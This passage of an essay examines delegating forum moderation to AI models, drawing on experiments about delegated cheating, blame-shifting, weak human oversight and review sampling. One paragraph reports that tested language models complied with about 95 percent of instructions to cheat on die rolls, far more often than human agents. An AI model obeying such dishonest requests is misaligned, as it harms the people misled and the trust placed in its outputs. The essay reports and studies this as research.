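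The dial had seven settings and only one was for full accuracy, so people who picked a setting carelessly would usually have counted as dishonest. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls. Köbis and colleagues think that cheating lowers people's self-respect, but less so when they don't have to spell it out. Writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" makes the cheating hard to deny. Someone using the dial doesn't have to write such a rule, because the machine works out how to make the money.

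The forum's owners could do something similar with a loosely worded policy. Suppose a church advertises on the forum and the owners are tired of members criticizing it. They would be embarrassed to write "delete criticism of our advertiser", but they could write "keep discussion of religion constructive" and mention in the prompt that the church is a valued partner. The model may then delete much of the same criticism. The owners would be enforcing a standard that they chose but would not defend, and they could tell themselves that they never asked for it.

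A written policy differs from a dial, however, because it puts the request into words. In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in their own words for either a language model or a human agent. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, and they asked machines for it no more often than they asked people. In a version about taxes, participants declared their earnings and paid 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. There they wanted machines to declare slightly less of their income than human agents, 82.9 percent compared with 85.0 percent. So most people seem to stay fairly honest when they put a request into words. Köbis and colleagues did not compare vague written instructions with precise ones. A reasonable guess is that a policy works more like the dial if it only names an aim, and more like the rules if it describes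 which posts should come down.

The human and model agents differed much more. People complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The models complied with about 95 percent of them in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all old now. A general reminder about fairness reduced compliance somewhat, but an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instruction, reduced it most.

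An organization that replaces moderators with a model may also lose people who would have objected. A moderator who notices that she is mostly deleting complaints about an advertiser can refuse, or tell the members. In the grants case, nobody between Fox's question and the termination letters could have effectively refused or alerted others.

The die task is a poor analogy for the forum because a die roll is unambiguous, so participants knew when they were lying. Owners who stretch "demean" to cover an awkward critic may sincerely believe they are applying their rule. They could guard against this by writing down how they would decide twenty borderline posts, including some about their advertiser, before they see how the model classifies them.

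### How much blame moves with the decision

People may also delegate to avoid blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied this among students in Zurich, without any AI. In groups of four, the first player could split 20 points equally, take 9 and give the second player 9 and the other two 1 each, or leave the choice to the second player. Afterwards, one of the other two could give up a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

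First players who chose the unequal split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated the choice and the second player chose the unequal split, they lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. First players seem to have anticipated this, since 56 percent of them delegated when punishment was possible, compared with only 17 percent when it wasn't. Delegating also earned them more on average (5.93 points) than choosing either the equal split (4.80) or the unequal one (4.73).

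In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a die, which would pick the unequal split with probability 0.4. This reduced his punishment for an unequal split by 36 percent, from 4.64 points to 2.98, compared with 69 percent when he delegated to a person. Delegating to a model classifier might reduce punishment by an amount between these two, because a classifier interprets a rule, unlike a die, but nobody can take points away from it.

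In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because whoever screened the applications had rated women lower. Some participants read that the screener was a human resources specialist, others that it was a self-learning algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the gap. The researchers recruited more participants after the first 240 showed no significant difference, but five further experiments found the same gap.

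The benefit to the company itself is less clear. In another experiment, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at the company before and after revealing the discrimination. Before the discrimination was revealed, participants were more outraged at a company that used an algorithm (24 points) than at one that used a specialist (11 points). Afterwards the averages were 65 and 60, and the difference was not significant. When participants rated two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly, at 54 points compared with 60.

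Later experiments point the other way. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a person for the same act. The results may differ because attitudes to AI have changed, or because small differences in the stories matter a lot. Rival laboratories don't explain the difference, since Bigman worked on both projects.

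The forum's owners therefore can't count on people to blame the model instead of them, but they have some reason to hope for it. These experiments measure whom people blame, and people can blame the wrong person. When the first player passed the choice on, he knew that the second player might be greedy, and he still collected his 9 points.

### Reviewers who see the verdict first

Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" to check the machine is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government.

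In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who works on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they tend to follow bad advice and are poor at telling when to override it. He also found that, because the policies are based on the assumption that oversight works, they make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Working conditions make oversight harder, since overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Green said in remarks reported by Hindi (2025) in *Green*.

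Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for it and did not find it. Participants received a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and both groups followed it about equally often. The last experiment repeated the test on 1,345 civil servants and had the same result.

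The experiments found that people did not trust the algorithm more than the expert. This is only limited reassurance, because people who defer too readily to both would produce the same result.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If people follow advice selectively, a reviewer might overturn the model's verdicts on jokes by members she likes and let the others stand, and the forum could then cite her reversals as proof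 that she used her own judgment.

The forum's reviewer also gets more than a prediction. She reads a fluent argument for the verdict, and a model can usually write one for the opposite verdict too. The owners could use this to measure how much the model sways her and her colleagues. They would take 100 old borderline posts and show each to two reviewers, one with the label "violates" and a supporting rationale, the other with "does not violate" and a rationale for that. Suppose the reviewers would delete 60 of the posts with the first label and 30 of the same posts with the second. The label then decided about 30 verdicts that the forum would have recorded as human judgments. (Some reviewers would disagree without any label, so the posts should be assigned at random.)

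People don't always defer to automated systems, even when those systems flag the same post repeatedly. Meta's automated systems flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two reviewers then reached opposite conclusions about it. Meta's policy experts decided that the video broke no rule, and in 2024 the Oversight Board agreed. The reviewers' disagreement and the later decisions look like real judgment, but very few posts get four rounds of human review.

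### Blame without control

A reviewer with little real influence over the verdicts can make things worse, because she may be blamed for them anyway. Danaher borrowed Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) developed the idea from well-known accidents, such as the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. After ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at that height and who later received much of the blame. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography.

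The reviewer who upheld the organist's deletion after forty seconds fits this description well. She did not choose the model or write the rule, and she can't ask the organist anything. But the forum's records identify her as the person who reviewed the case. If the deletion turns out to be a mistake, the owners can say that the software worked as intended and that she should have caught the error.

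The owners may escape blame even if everyone knows how little the reviewer could do. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* reports an experiment in which people evaded blame by delegating to intermediaries who had no power over the outcome. This goes further than Bartling and Fischbacher's result, because their second player was free to choose the equal split. Michael McDonald's typed signature on the grant letters served a similar purpose, although he had far more authority than the reviewer.

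To tell whether a reviewer has control, we should look at how much extra work it takes her to disagree. Suppose the forum requires her to write two sentences when she restores a post, but none when she upholds a deletion. If the sentences take a minute and she has 48 seconds per appeal, each restored post puts her behind. She will restore fewer posts as the day goes on, whatever she thinks of them. The forum could require two sentences for both decisions, or for neither, and give her enough time.

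Green would put the burden on the institution instead. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before it adopts one. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan. Before relying on the reviewer, the forum's owners could gather such evidence by slipping old posts that they know the model misjudged into her queue. If they add 50 and she restores 15, she has caught 30 percent of the errors under ordinary working conditions.

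### How many errors a sample can reach

Careful reviewers can still only judge the posts they see. Suppose a large platform's model returns 1,000,000 verdicts a day, 3 percent of them wrong, and people check a random 0.1 percent. They read 1,000 posts and find about 30 of the 30,000 wrong verdicts, so about 29,970 stand. That volume is realistic for the largest companies. In *Who watches the automated watchmen*, a blog post from the moderation software vendor Checkstep, a former member of Meta's adult nudity team recalls more than a million reported items a day on that subject alone.

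The sample is quite good at measuring the error rate. With 1,000 posts and a true rate of 3 percent, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011

or about one percentage point either way. After thirty days it shrinks to about 0.2 points. The platform can therefore tell whether the model has become worse since last month, and whether a new version is better.

Human review measures a model's error rate accurately only if the reviewers judge independently. If they see the model's verdicts first and approve half of its mistakes, a platform whose model is wrong 3 percent of the time will measure an error rate of 1.5 percent. Reviewers should write down their own verdict before they see the model's.

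A random sample also contains few posts from small groups. If 5 posts in 1,000 are in Maghrebi Arabic, the reviewers see about five of them a day. Even if the model gets a fifth of those wrong, that is only one error a day, and the problem may go unnoticed for weeks. The platform has to sample such languages more heavily and hire people who can read them.

But even with a better sample, almost none of the million authors get a human judgment. The organist has a one in a thousand chance that somebody will look at her post, and having an unusual case doesn't raise that chance.

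### Appeals and uncertain cases

Platforms have better ways than random selection to choose which posts people review. They can wait for appeals or have software send reviewers the cases about which the model seems least certain, which engineers call routing. The table compares these methods under invented assumptions. The model deletes 100,000 posts a day, 10,000 of them wrongly, and wrongly leaves up 20,000 others. Users appeal 5 percent of wrong deletions and 2 percent of correct ones. Routing sends reviewers the 20,000 least certain verdicts, which contain 30 percent of all errors. A moderator takes two minutes to review each post and works eight hours a day.

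| Posts that people read | Number a day | Wrong verdicts among them | Moderators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 | 30 | 4 |
| Appeals | 2,300 | 500 | 10 |
| Uncertain verdicts | 20,000 | 9,000 | 83 |
| All deletions | 100,000 | 10,000 | 417 |
| Everything | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 4,167 |

Reading everything might not even help. Suppose the model is wrong in a share *e* of the cases that a reviewer reads. She corrects a share *d* of its errors, but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct verdicts. The share of wrong verdicts after review is

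*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If the reviewer corrects 60 percent of the errors and wrongly overturns 3 percent of the correct verdicts, reviewing everything raises the error rate from 3 percent to about 4.1 percent. She sees so many correct verdicts that her mistaken reversals outnumber her corrections. Among the appeals in the table, about 22 percent of the verdicts are wrong, and the same reviewer cuts that to 11 percent. So a fallible reviewer helps most where the model is often wrong. But this calculation counts only errors. Supporters of individual judgment may think a person should read a post before the forum condemns its author, even if she is slightly less accurate than the model.

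Appeals also have the advantage that the person asking for a judgment can add facts. The organist can explain that she belongs to the congregation. But in the example, 9,500 of the 10,000 people whose posts were wrongly removed don't appeal. Some don't know that they can, some can't write in a language that the platform handles well, and others have given up. As Green points out about government decisions, review after the fact does little for people who lack the means or the knowledge to ask for it. Appeals against deletions also don't help believers who see a sneer that the model left up.

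Appeals can also mislead the platform about where its model is failing. Suppose half of the 10,000 wrongful deletions are in English and half in Arabic, and 8 percent of the English speakers appeal but only 2 percent of the Arabic speakers do. The platform receives 400 justified appeals in English and 100 in Arabic. It might conclude that the model does better in Arabic, when Arabic speakers are just less likely to appeal.

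Routing doesn't depend on complaints, but it finds only the errors where the model reported low confidence, and tests by Casanova and colleagues showed that a model's reported confidence can be a poor guide. In the example, 21,000 of the 30,000 errors never reach a person because the model reported high confidence. A random sample remains useful because it is the only one of the three methods that can show how many errors the other two miss.

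### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's proposals

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) set out EFF's remedies in July. They accept that companies will keep automating, and make eight recommendations to companies and lawmakers. They say automated tools should help human moderators, not replace them, for example by flagging and ranking posts while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. Users should be able to appeal and explain the context, and human moderators should decide the appeals promptly. Companies should say when and how they use automation, and regularly audit their systems for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. They should also check their suppliers against the same principles.

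The audits address a weakness of appeals, since an audit can find errors even if nobody appeals. According to York and McSherry, documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Meta showed that its tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. Researchers in the region say that too much content is still removed and that ways to get errors corrected have "all but collapsed".

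Following the first recommendation for every verdict would probably be unaffordable. But if the platform in the table had a person confirm only the deletions, it would need about 417 moderators, or fewer if it left obvious spam to the software. A company with a million verdicts a day could afford that. Meta is moving in the opposite direction. *AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?* (WorldbyStorm, 2026) quotes a Guardian report in which employees say that layoffs severely affected the company's reviewing staff. Confirming deletions would not help the people targeted by the 20,000 posts that the model wrongly left up, and it would expose more people to disturbing material. EFF itself counts relief from that work among the main benefits of automation.

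Requiring humans to decide appeals is a more modest demand, which would take ten moderators in the example, but it goes beyond what European law clearly requires. Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the law requires people to supervise the complaints system as a whole but not necessarily each decision. EFF's wording would still allow a company to give the appeals to someone in the position of the forum's reviewer, with 48 seconds for each and the model's rationale already on her screen. To get a human judgment from her, the company would have to let her read the post and the author's explanation before the rationale, give her as long as she needs, and accept that on some days she will restore many posts.
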